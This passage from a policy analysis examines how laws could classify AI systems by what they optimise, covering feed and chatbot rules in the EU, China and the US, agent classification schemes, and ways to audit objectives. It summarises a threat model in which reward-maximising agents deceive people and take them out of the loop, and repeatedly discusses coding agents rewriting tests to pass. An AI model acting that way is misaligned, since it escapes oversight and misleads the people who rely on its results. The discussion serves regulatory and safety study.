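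The Commission's case against TikTok supports this objection. In February it found that tools were ineffective because users could dismiss them and parents had to learn how they worked, and in November it found that a button for rejecting videos did not reliably change the feed. The proposed switches could work better because a feature stays off once it is switched off, whereas users can dismiss a reminder with a tap. The draft also bans designs that undermine compliance, which should rule out hiding the switch. But many people never change a default. EDRi's preferred solution would protect them, though people who like autoplay would have to take an extra step.

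Neither solution would change what the feed maximises. Someone who turns off autoplay and endless scrolling still gets videos ranked by predicted watch time, but has to tap for the next one.

### China's rules on models and design goals

China more directly regulates what developers build. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to set up algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. This ban applies across fields, including shopping, news and video. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations.

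In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft would prohibit providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically, or induce addiction and dependence. Providers would also have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let users of emotional companions leave without obstruction.

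A ban on a design goal can miss the objective a company actually sets. Companies rarely write "induce dependence" in a specification. They write "raise 30-day retention", and dependence may be one way the system achieves that. If an official had to prove that dependence was the aim, most companies would have a defence. The AI Act's ban on manipulation avoids this problem by covering systems whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The draft's rules on reminders and exits would be easier to enforce because an inspector can test them with an ordinary account.

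### American feeds, chatbots and juries

New York and California passed laws on "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. The laws define these feeds mainly by the data they use, rather than by how addictive they are. In New York, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or the user's device, with exceptions for things such as accounts the user has chosen to follow. A platform needs a parent's consent to show one to a minor. The definition therefore covers a feed that predicts which videos a teenager would later call worthwhile, because the prediction uses personal data, but not a feed that shows every teenager the same highly absorbing videos.

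California also came close to regulating a chatbot's objective. Assembly Bill 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably, among other harms, optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails. It also covered chatbots that could foreseeably put validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, which is a fair description of sycophancy. Under the engagement clause, a company could still have maximised return visits as long as the guardrails held.

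Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it was so broad that it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. On the same day he signed Senate Bill 243, which has applied since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine, but the law does not restrict what developers maximise.

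Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and criticises many of them for copying age checks and blanket bans from social media rules. In Congress, the Addictive Design Act would ban companies from offering minors chatbots with addictive features. According to Prokerala's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), these include avatars, typing bubbles, memory of earlier conversations and sessions longer than two hours. A maths tutor that remembers which fractions a pupil got wrong would have one of these features, while a plain-text chatbot that flatters its users for 90 minutes a day might have none.

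American courts usually look at effects after the harm has happened. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded damages to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers concentrated on design because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. A jury doesn't have to say how much of the harm came from ranking, endless scrolling or notifications, so a verdict gives engineers little guidance on what to change. Settlements can be more specific, but EU officials told reporters that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

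### Which systems still fall through

The table shows which other EU rules matter most for the kinds of system that the AI Act's list leaves out.

| System | What it maximises | Main rules today | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed on a very large platform | Watch time | DSA duties to assess and reduce risks | Limits on engagement signals for children; off switches |
| Feed on a medium-sized platform | Watch time | DSA transparency and protection of minors | The same |
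| Text-only companion app | Return visits | AI Act bans and transparency duties | Limits on simulated relationships with minors; possibly off switches |
| Language tutor | Daily streaks | General consumer law | An off switch for streaks |
| General chatbot | User approval | AI Act duties for large models; DSA duties for ChatGPT's search | Limits on simulated relationships with minors |
| Coding agent | Tests passed | AI Act duties for large models, if it runs on one | Nothing specific |

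The DSA fills much of the gap for the largest feeds, and it predates the AI Act. Its main weakness is slow enforcement. The TikTok proceedings are nearly three years old and have produced no final decision on the feed. AI companions would be the next best covered, but only if the proposals pass, and adults would get much less protection than children.

Nearly all of these laws treat the harm as too much use or too much attachment, as the table's last two systems show. Flattery can cause harm in a single short conversation, for example by persuading someone that they owe nobody an apology, and a limit on hours or a switch for autoplay would not prevent that. California's vetoed bill was unusual in addressing this kind of harm.

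A coding agent that fakes its tests is even further from what these laws cover. Nobody uses it compulsively, its customer is often a business, and the people it harms may never know it exists. The Digital Fairness Act could require a language tutor to let users turn off streaks, but it has no equivalent requirement for an agent rewarded for passing tests that it can rewrite.

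## How could AI systems, including agents, be classified by what they optimise?

An AI agent may both write code and plan holidays, so its provider can't tie it to one use. It also chooses its own intermediate steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that people can give such a system an end goal and some constraints and leave it to find the means. A driverless taxi service wouldn't be workable if passengers had to specify every action needed to reach their destination.

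Suppose a café owner tells an agent to fill next week's shifts. The agent might advertise the job, read the replies and rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. But the owner asked only for staff, and the provider may have sold the agent as an office assistant.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) fault the Act for relying on a static intended purpose. They argue that a developer can't foresee an agent's intermediate steps, because the agent works in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. This claim is too strong, because they also say that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. A developer who lets an agent send emails and spend money can't predict each message or purchase, but knows that it will do both.

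Osmond and Jego want the law to address these instructions and permissions. Other researchers focus on what a system is built to achieve, but disagree about which feature of an objective matters.

### Agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, single out what they call long-term planning agents. The podcast host Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen in 2024, gives their definition. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and the argument runs roughly like this:

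1. Developers train the agent to maximise its reward over a long period.
2. People control the reward and can withhold it.
3. A sufficiently capable agent would expect more reward if it controlled the supply itself.
4. People could still interfere, so the agent has an incentive to deceive them and take them out of the loop.

This argument hardly depends on what the agent is rewarded for. One of the article's examples, quoted in Judgment Misguided's *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), is an agent that maximises profit on an online retail platform. An agent that raised money for a hospital would have the same incentive.

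Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Testers who gave the agent a real chance to escape control might lose control of it, and a fake chance would work only until the agent recognised the test. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. The measures they discuss include mandatory reporting and production controls.

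A law would also have to define "sufficiently capable". Cohen told Kraus that regulators could list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing power it takes to train an agent that has them. The law would exempt systems trained with less computing power and systems that only imitate people. Cohen accepts that it would stop some harmless agents, because nobody yet knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones.

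The blog Judgment Misguided objects that reinforcement only makes a response more likely and need not make a system value reward. The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners fits that description. But later versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they predicted a grader would reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce something closer to what Cohen and colleagues fear, although seeking a high grade on a coding task is still far less extreme than taking over infrastructure.

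"Time horizon" can mean how long a system works on a task or how far ahead its objective counts consequences, and a law would need to distinguish the two. A coding agent may work for a week and be scored only on whether its code passes the tests at the end. A feed ranks posts in a fraction of a second, but its owner may keep the version that brings the most people back after 30 days. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that do the long-range planning themselves, so an ordinary feed falls outside their class.

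Shortening the horizon over which a system optimises is one possible remedy. Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and optimises only the reward within the current episode, which ends before anyone can open the door. The agent would have no incentive to influence the outside world, but Cohen concedes that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some commercial uses. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026) lists short horizons, imitation and pessimism (preparing for the worst plausible case) as solutions that appear to reduce a system's capability. If they do, companies that adopt them will fall behind those that don't, and Cohen concludes that countries will need to coordinate.

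### Sixteen reasons to recommend something

Franck and Peitz (2026) classify the objectives themselves in *Recommendation Power*. They compare a platform's recommendations with an "independent-advice" benchmark and name fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate gain | Income from other firms' sales; income from the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating space for advertising; learning users' preferences |
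| Future gain | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; dependence on the company's other products; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Engagement is only one of the sixteen. A shop that earns commission has a different reason to give bad advice, which a rule about watch time or return visits wouldn't affect. Not every departure from the benchmark is harmful, since a platform may demote a product for being dangerous.

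A practical test based on the benchmark is to check whether an agent's recommendation changes with the commission its owner earns. Suppose a shopping agent can recommend a £30 kettle that earns its owner £1 in commission or a £45 kettle that earns £4, and both would suit the buyer equally well. If the agent picks the £30 kettle when the commissions are equal but the £45 kettle when they are not, the commission has cost the buyer £15 to earn the owner an extra £3. An independent adviser would recommend the £30 kettle in both cases.

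European law already restricts some of these departures. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Franck and Peitz note that the Act regulates the power to recommend only indirectly, through duties on ranking, data and transparency. They also discuss the difference between seeing how a recommender is designed and knowing its objective.

Their list covers platforms, so it has no entry for a coding agent rewarded for passing tests. It also names business aims rather than the measurable scores engineers work with. "Engagement and retention" could mean minutes watched today or visits next month, and optimising for each can lead to different recommendations.

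### What an objective leaves out

Chang asks what an objective fails to count. Chang would require a system to answer three questions before it acts:

- Over what period do consequences count?
- Whose welfare counts?
- Which losses can't be undone or compensated?

If any answer is "nothing", the developer would have to say so explicitly. For example, a developer who decides to ignore people outside the company would have to record and justify that decision.

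For the agent that cleans up a repository, the questions would be whether the score counts next year's repairs, whether it counts effects on people who rely on the software, and whether anyone can restore a deleted file. Chang keeps the answers separate because, in a single total, planning further ahead could offset harm to people outside the company. Leaving a harm out of the score isn't always wrong, and causing harm can be justified. A surgeon, for example, causes a patient immediate harm, but with consent and for a proportionate benefit.

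One of Chang's brief examples strongly supports looking at objectives. An AI system that searches for medicines could turn into one that searches for harmful substances if someone reversed the sign of part of its objective. The field, model and computing power could all stay the same.

Chang proposes this as a layer of software above the optimiser and does not turn it into a legal class. The paper gives no formulas for measuring the answers and no experimental results. A regulator could still put the questions in a form that developers must fill in, though a developer who had never thought about a group of people could leave that group out of the form too.

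### Limits on optimisation

Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, propose letting companies maximise profit, attention or anything else until this measurably harms the health of a population. They therefore don't sort objectives into good and bad ones. They distinguish acute harms, such as a threat sent to one person, from structural harms, which build up as a group of people use a product over time. Moderators can remove a threatening post, but they can't prevent a structural harm this way because no single post causes it.

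Their system would work roughly like this:

1. Experts choose a few measures of population health. Lubin and Gilbert suggest starting with mental health and social trust.
2. The company tests product changes on randomly chosen users, as large platforms already do, and surveys them. A standard depression questionnaire can have as few as two questions.
3. Analysts examine groups such as teenage girls separately, because an average can hide serious harm to a small group.
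4. If a change harms a group, the result limits what the company may optimise, much as a circuit breaker limits a current.

The company could choose its product features, but not the health measures. Lubin and Gilbert think companies could begin voluntarily, though their public health model points to an agency that sets targets and carries out inspections. They compare posts to water, websites to pumps and unintended feedback loops to the risk of infection. Nineteenth-century reformers acted against epidemics before scientists agreed on how diseases spread, and a regulator could likewise act on a measured harm before anyone had fully explained it.

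The method suits large platforms best. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial needs about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. A trial on a companion app with 10,000 users, split into halves, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.056 standard deviations or more, so the app might do modest harm and still pass.

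Randomised trials can also miss the most structural harms, such as a change in how politicians write, because such a change affects people in both the treatment and control groups. Lubin and Gilbert's plan includes natural experiments across whole platforms, which could help, but their results would be harder to interpret.

### What agency-based schemes measure

Several researchers would classify agents by how they act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate them from 0 to 5 on four properties:

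- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without outside direction.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect an environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters. A robot with few powers in the physical world can rate as high as a system with much more influence that works only through people.
- **Goal complexity** is how difficult a goal the agent can pursue. It depends on things such as the number of steps, subgoals and trade-offs.
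- **Generality** is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

They apply the scales to a Go-playing program, two chatbots and a driverless car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles show why a chatbot may need closer supervision once it can control a browser, even if the underlying model is the same. They also help match safeguards to agents. A summarising tool may need only occasional review, while a highly autonomous agent may need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it.

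But the profiles omit what the goal is. Suppose developers tuned two shopping agents with the same model, tools and spending limit, one on commission earned and the other on whether buyers were still satisfied a month later. Both would get the same four ratings, though only the first would be rewarded for steering buyers to more expensive products. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 scholarly works, also lists goal complexity among the attributes of agents, but this too describes how demanding a goal is, not what it is.

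The complexity scale can put careful developers at a disadvantage, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat a goal as more complex when it has constraints and competing aims. An agent told to earn as much commission as possible has a simpler goal than one told to find a good product, stay within a budget and protect the buyer's privacy. This is a sensible measure of how hard an agent's work is to check, but it would be a poor measure of how much harm the agent is likely to do.

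Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a simpler measure, the number of actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. Osogami argues that computing power used in training is a poor guide to agents because much of their reasoning ability comes from computation they do while running. In the simplest version, regulators could allow runs of 100 actions once they knew that runs of up to 99 carried very low risk. Supervisors can count actions without measuring the state of the world.

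The count is based on the assumption that developers can recognise harmful actions and exclude them beforehand, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself. A routine action such as deleting a folder, though, is disastrous if there's no backup. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, for which very long sequences of actions may well matter most. But for an agent that can empty a bank account in one step, the actions it's allowed to take matter more than the number of steps.

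*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes tracking who makes decisions, how independently the system works and who is accountable for the results. A system that flags suspicious payments for a person to review would need fewer safeguards than the same system once it can refuse payments itself. The scheme would also register gradual changes, such as doctors no longer questioning a tool that officially only gives advice. Like the other agency-based schemes, it would not distinguish the two shopping agents.

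### Six systems side by side

The two tables below combine these proposals as an illustration. Two of the columns come from the earlier evidence on changing preferences and on strong and weak optimisation. None of the researchers proposes this combination. The six systems are invented, and the entries are judgements that an official could dispute.

| System | Objective | Who bears the omitted costs | Can it change the people it measures? |
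|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Resemblance to past hires | Rejected applicants | Hardly |
| Chronological feed | None beyond showing the newest posts first | Users who miss older posts | No, because it measures nobody |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Predicted clicks, replies and watch time | Users, and people whom popular posts attack | Yes, through their interests and the accounts they follow |
| Companion app | Return visits, used to choose between versions | Users, their friends and families | Yes, by increasing their attachment |
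| Coding agent | Share of tests passed | People who use or maintain the software | It measures no people, but it can change the tests |
| Shopping agent | Commission earned | Buyers and rival sellers | Yes, by changing what they think they need |

| System | Time horizon | Strength of optimisation | Actions open to it | Likely AI Act class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | One vacancy | Moderate: picks a few applicants from hundreds, by a fixed formula | Rank a list | High-risk |
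| Chronological feed | None | None | Sort posts by date | None; probably not an AI system |
| Engagement-ranked feed | The next reaction; weeks if A/B tests decide what stays | Strong: many posts to choose from and constant retraining | Choose and order posts | Not listed |
| Companion app | Days or weeks | Depends on how many versions the company tests | Converse, remember, send notifications | Not listed if text-only |
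| Coding agent | One task, from minutes to days | Strong: many scored attempts in training | Edit and delete files, run programs | Not listed if its provider consistently limits it to programming |
| Shopping agent | One purchase | Strong only if commission affects training or ranking | Search, recommend, spend money | Not listed if its provider consistently limits it to shopping |

The AI Act puts only the CV screener in its high-risk class. The two feeds have the same use but differ in almost every other column. The companion app and the shopping agent have different uses, but both can gain by changing what their users want. The coding agent shows that it is better to ask whether a system can change whatever its developers use to measure it, which might be a person, a test or a record of sales, than to ask only whether it can change people.

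A system's objective can differ from its company's business model. The company behind the shopping agent may earn commission while its engineers score the agent only on how well products match what buyers ask for. The agent then has no commission objective, although the company has an incentive to give it one.

The CV screener looks fairly mild on the questions about objectives, since it hardly changes anyone, does not plan and can only rank a list. It needs strict rules because of how it is used. A rejected applicant may lose a year's income and not find out why the software put them last. Applicants need accurate data, human oversight and a way to challenge the result, whatever the screener maximises.

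The objective matters, since a screener that looks for people like past hires can repeat past discrimination. But if its developers instead had it predict how well each applicant would do the job, even good predictions would be wrong about some people, and a classification based only on objectives would give those people no particular protection.

### Doesn't every commercial system maximise something?

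One objection to objective-based classification is that it would cover almost every system. A route planner minimises journey time, a spam filter maximises correct decisions and a shop's owner tries to increase sales. Of the six systems above, only the chronological feed would fall outside the class, and even its owner hopes that people will use it. A law that applied to any system with an objective would therefore burden thousands of harmless products.

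The objection is weaker if the law covers only systems that can raise their score by causing harm that their objective omits, and can also influence what their developers measure. Those conditions would exclude the CV screener, which would remain high-risk because of its use, but the class would still include the engagement-ranked feed, the companion app, the coding agent and the shopping agent. A spam filter that learns from users' corrections could influence its measurements a little, but making people worse at recognising spam would not raise its score.

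A crossword app that chooses puzzles by how often they bring users back is harder to exclude. It may meet both conditions, because it can build a habit that makes people lose some sleep. But if it offers everyone the same puzzle each day, it has little power to exploit one person's weaknesses. A companion app has more, because it can remember a user's divorce and mention it when the user says goodnight. So the law would also need a condition about capability.

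Regulators could also follow Lubin and Gilbert and leave every objective legal until someone measures a harm. That would avoid restricting the crossword app, but some people would be harmed before regulators had the evidence to act. Waiting makes more sense for a feed, whose owner can reverse a change within days, than for an agent that can delete records or spend someone's savings.

### The case for combining use, objective and capability

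A system's objective suggests which kind of harm to look for, its use shows how much people could lose, and its capability shows how far it could go in causing that harm. A combined scheme could keep the Annex III list and also regulate other systems based on their objective and capability. The next table applies this to the six systems.

| System | Reason to check it | What the provider might have to test |
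|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Use | Errors, discrimination and whether applicants can get a human review |
| Chronological feed | None | Nothing under this scheme |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Objective and number of users | Sleep, compulsive use and hostility |
| Companion app | Objective, and use by lonely people | Dependence, and how it responds when users try to leave |
| Coding agent | Objective and permissions | Whether it alters tests or deletes files |
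| Shopping agent | Objective and power to spend | Whether it recommends the same products when commissions are equal |

A list of uses alone couldn't produce the last column, because it gives no reason to test a shopping agent with equal commissions. The duties could also vary with capability. A coding agent that only suggests changes might need a short test, while one that can publish software without approval might need continuous monitoring. A ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose would apply only to the most capable systems.

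The main drawback of classifying AI systems by what they optimise is complexity, as with other fuller classifications. A small company can more easily tell whether it sells recruitment software than whether its app can change people. Regulators could limit the work by asking about the objective only when a system has many users, learns from individual behaviour or can take actions that are hard to reverse.

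Classes would also need to be fairly stable, because a company can't go through a new legal assessment every time it adjusts a number such as X's reply weight. Engin and Hand warn that categories which change too quickly create uncertainty, and suggest basing them on measured dimensions with thresholds that regulators can adjust. Doctors classify weight this way using body mass index, a continuous measure on which 25 marks the start of "overweight" and 30 the start of "obese". A change in ranking weights might require a new assessment only if it moved the feed's results past a set threshold.

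In the United States, such a law could also conflict with free speech. R Street's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), a think-tank study, argues that heavy regulation of how platforms select content invites government control over information and raises constitutional concerns. This objection applies more strongly to a law that dictates which posts a feed favours than to one that requires the feed's owner to measure users' sleep, and it has little bearing on a coding agent that rewrites its tests.

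Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies build one agent. An AI laboratory might train a model to pass tests, and a retailer might then connect it to a payment system and tune it to earn more commission. Osmond and Jego point out that a business fundamentally changes what a system can do when it puts someone else's model into an agent loop and gives it access to a live database. Under a combined scheme, the laboratory could be responsible for what its training rewarded, and the retailer for the commission and the payment system. The retailer would still need to know whether the model had already learned to deceive the people who score it, and only the laboratory may have the records needed to find out.

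## Can an outsider find out what a system optimises?

A law that classified systems by objective would work only if someone outside the company could check what a system optimises. Outsiders still can't say with confidence what X's feed maximises, even though X has published more of its ranking software than any other large social network.

### What X's published code settles

*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines the first release of the code, from March 2023. The code did not include the weights, which the company's engineers changed often and stored separately, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

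In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0. X supplies the real values while the system is running, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment, so there may be several formulas to disclose at any moment. The release also contained old code that the current feed never runs, including references to 17 engagement weights from 2023. A reader who didn't check which code was in use could have described an objective that X had abandoned.

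X left the weights out of its next release, in January 2026, "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It published working weights on 13 August. Under these weights, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

A post's score depends on predicted probabilities as well as weights. A reply adds 0.2 to the score if its weight is 10 and its predicted probability is 2 per cent, but also if its weight is 2 and its probability is 10 per cent. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the model that makes the predictions, and X (2026) released a miniature version of it in May.

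The list of predicted reactions also changes. In 2023 Narayanan saw no sign that the formula used "dwell", meaning a pause over a post while scrolling, and welcomed this because people pause over trashy posts they would never share. X's notes from May 2026 include dwell among 15 predicted actions. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August release had about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at a post. None of these changes required a change to the feed's stated purpose.

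A complete and accurate formula could still mislead. Suppose a video app ranks clips by predicted answers to a survey question and publishes the formula. Its engineers try twenty wordings of the question and keep the one that brings the most people back after a month. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't show that the company chose the wording to maximise return visits.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

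### From design choices to objectives

Someone who knew a system's every setting might still not know why each was chosen. A booking site could list a hotel first because guests like it, because the hotel paid, or because the site owns a share of it. Franck and Peitz describe an inferential gap between a platform's "design levers", such as ranking and default settings, and its objectives, which they discuss in terms of counterfactuals, incentives and effects.

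For a counterfactual check in the hotel example, an investigator would remove the payment and see whether the hotel still came first. They could also compare what the site earns from each hotel, and whether guests who book the top one pay more or complain more. None of this is conclusive alone, because the hotel that pays the most may also be the best. But if the hotel drops to ninth place without the payment, and guests are no happier there than elsewhere, relevance is a poor explanation for its top ranking. Franck and Peitz also consider when a regulator should intervene despite some doubt about the objective.

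The gap is narrower if a law applies based only on what a system's scores reward. An inspector could establish that commission is part of the score without proving why managers included it.

### What each method needs and can show

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared objective | A duty to report, with penalties for false reports | What the company says it maximises | The company writes it |
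| Code and weights | Publication or an official order | How predictions become a ranking | Often omits the model and the reasons for keeping changes |
| Internal experiments | Records of tests and of the changes kept | What the company gives up to gain something else | The company may supply selected records |
| Test accounts | Accounts that follow a script | How a feed responds to one kind of behaviour | Scripts are a poor copy of people |
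| Donated data | Volunteers who share what they see | What real users receive | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Behavioural tests | Permission to query a trained model | What the model does in the situations tested | It may act differently elsewhere |

**Declared objectives.** The technical file that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems includes what a system "is designed to optimise for", which a provider could state in one line. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much fuller document, with six sections covering basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance plans.

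The most useful question is which measures designers use to tune a system but leave out of its reward. The answer would show what the video app above optimises, and would do the same for a companion app that trains on user ratings but keeps the version with the most return visits. Designers must also say how they combined several terms into one score, which measures they watch without rewarding, and what reward hacking they already know about in the field. They record each update and the reason for it in a changelog, and name in advance the events that would reopen the report, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold.

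The designers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback, helped Gilbert and colleagues write a sample Reward Report on it. The report raises questions such as whether conversation length counts as good performance, how often Meta would retrain the model, and what outputs would make Meta take it offline. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents Reward Reports as a tool for regulators as well as designers. A Reward Report proves only what the company has said, but investigators can check that dated statement against other evidence.

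**Internal experiments.** A company's A/B tests can reveal its priorities more reliably than its formula does. The records below are invented.

| Change tested | Watch time | Satisfaction in surveys | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% | −0.5% | Yes |
| B | −0.5% | +1.0% | No |
| C | +0.5% | +0.5% | Yes |

Any company that valued both measures would keep C, so that decision doesn't show which it valued more. But if the company rejected B on these two measures alone, it considered half a per cent of watch time worth more than a full per cent of satisfaction. This means it valued a given percentage change in watch time more than twice as much as the same change in satisfaction, whatever its published principles. One such rejection might have another cause, such as a software fault or a high running cost. A hundred would be hard to explain that way, provided the investigator had seen all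 the tests.

**Test accounts and donated data.** Most outside research studies systems' outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code. A researcher might create two accounts that both linger on sad videos, but have only one tap "not interested" afterwards. If both feeds fill with sad videos, the researcher has good evidence that the tap does little.

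That still does not prove that the feed maximises watch time, because a system trained to predict survey answers could also use lingering as a clue to what people will say they enjoyed. Viewing time would then be an input rather than the objective, and the two accounts might see much the same videos under either objective. Donated data, such as the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected through a browser extension, records what real people see but has the same limit.

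Article 40 of the DSA could give outsiders some of a very large platform's records. Regulators can order the platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. The article doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

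Researchers have to know what to ask for, as X's paid blue checkmark shows. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X could see its effect. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. X could provide those scores without handing over the model.

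A legal right to data may not give researchers access in practice. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. The DSA's data-access article also covers only very large platforms and search engines, so researchers can't use it to study a small companion app or a coding agent.

**Behavioural tests.** A chatbot or agent has no ranking formula to disclose, so testers examine the trained model. They can ask the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions, or let a coding agent edit the tests its code must pass. They can also test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader, but this requires permission to train copies of the model. These tests provide evidence about the learned goal, but they can't establish whether a flattering reply came from training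 on thumbs-up clicks or from an instruction to be charming.

They can also miss behaviour that the model shows only towards a few users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, only 2 per cent of users were exploitable. A random sample of 50 users would have had a 36 per cent chance of including no exploitable users, and a tester would have needed to sample about 150 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

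### Would the system gain by influencing its users?

Causal incentive analysis starts from a known objective and works out what a system could gain from. It needs a map of what affects what, and doesn't require the trained model. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a feed that maximises clicks as an example. Their diagram, slightly simplified, has three boxes and three arrows:

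- An arrow runs from the posts that the feed shows to the user's clicks, because people click on what interests them.
- An arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinions, because reading can change minds.
- An arrow runs from the opinions to the clicks, because people with different opinions click on different things.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from its decision, through that thing, to its score. The user's opinions lie on such a chain, so the feed may gain by changing them. When a chain exists, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, but the real numbers might not, so a chain is a reason to investigate.

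The next table gives an example with invented numbers. A feed chooses whether to show a user a calm post or a stirring one, then shows an ordinary post the next day. The stirring post gets fewer clicks at first, but it leaves the user more excitable and so more likely to click the next day.

| What the score counts | Calm post | Stirring post |
|---|---|---|
| Today's click | **0.30** | 0.25 |
| Today's and tomorrow's clicks | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.45 = **0.70** |
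| Both clicks, as predicted for the user's original opinions | 0.30 + 0.30 = **0.60** | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 |

The last row follows a redesign proposed by Everitt and colleagues, who would reward the feed for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the score, because there is no longer an arrow from the new opinions to the score. The designers would have to keep the effect of earlier posts out of the prediction, for instance by training the model to predict how each post would do if shown on its own. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies similar reasoning to other delicate parts of an agent's environment.

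An inspector could use the same method on an agent. If a coding agent is scored on tests passed and can edit the tests, a chain runs from its actions through the test files to its score. Making the files read-only cuts that chain. The agent could still hard-code the expected answers, which is a separate chain that needs its own fix, such as tests the agent never sees.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that someone has to know the causal links in advance. The analysis also leaves out side effects. A feed might make its users angrier even if their anger didn't raise its score, and the diagram would correctly show no incentive to anger them.

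A regulator's most likely mistake would be to draw a causal diagram that leaves out part of the system. If a feed's ranking model is trained only on today's clicks, its training objective doesn't depend on how the feed changes users' later opinions. But the company may also choose between versions of the feed using A/B tests whose results do depend on those changes.

### Would companies simply relabel their objectives?

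A company that faced stricter rules for maximising watch time could rename its target, for example by training its feed on a "quality score" calculated from minutes watched. Bekavac and Mayer warn that a label's name is weak evidence of its criteria. In their example, files exported from a system of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, showed that it described certain blocked websites, including the BBC, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press, as being on a "safety blocklist".

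Splitting an objective across teams would be harder to detect. The ranking team could maximise survey answers while another team chose notifications based on return visits and managers chose between versions based on time spent. Each team could truthfully describe its own part as harmless or minor.

The AI Act's intended purpose has an equivalent weakness, because the provider describes that too and can change a chatbot's class by rewriting its manual and marketing. But a company can't completely disguise a use from its customers, since recruiters won't buy a product for ranking applicants unless the company tells them it does that. Users of a feed don't need to know what it maximises, so the company can misdescribe the objective without losing sales.

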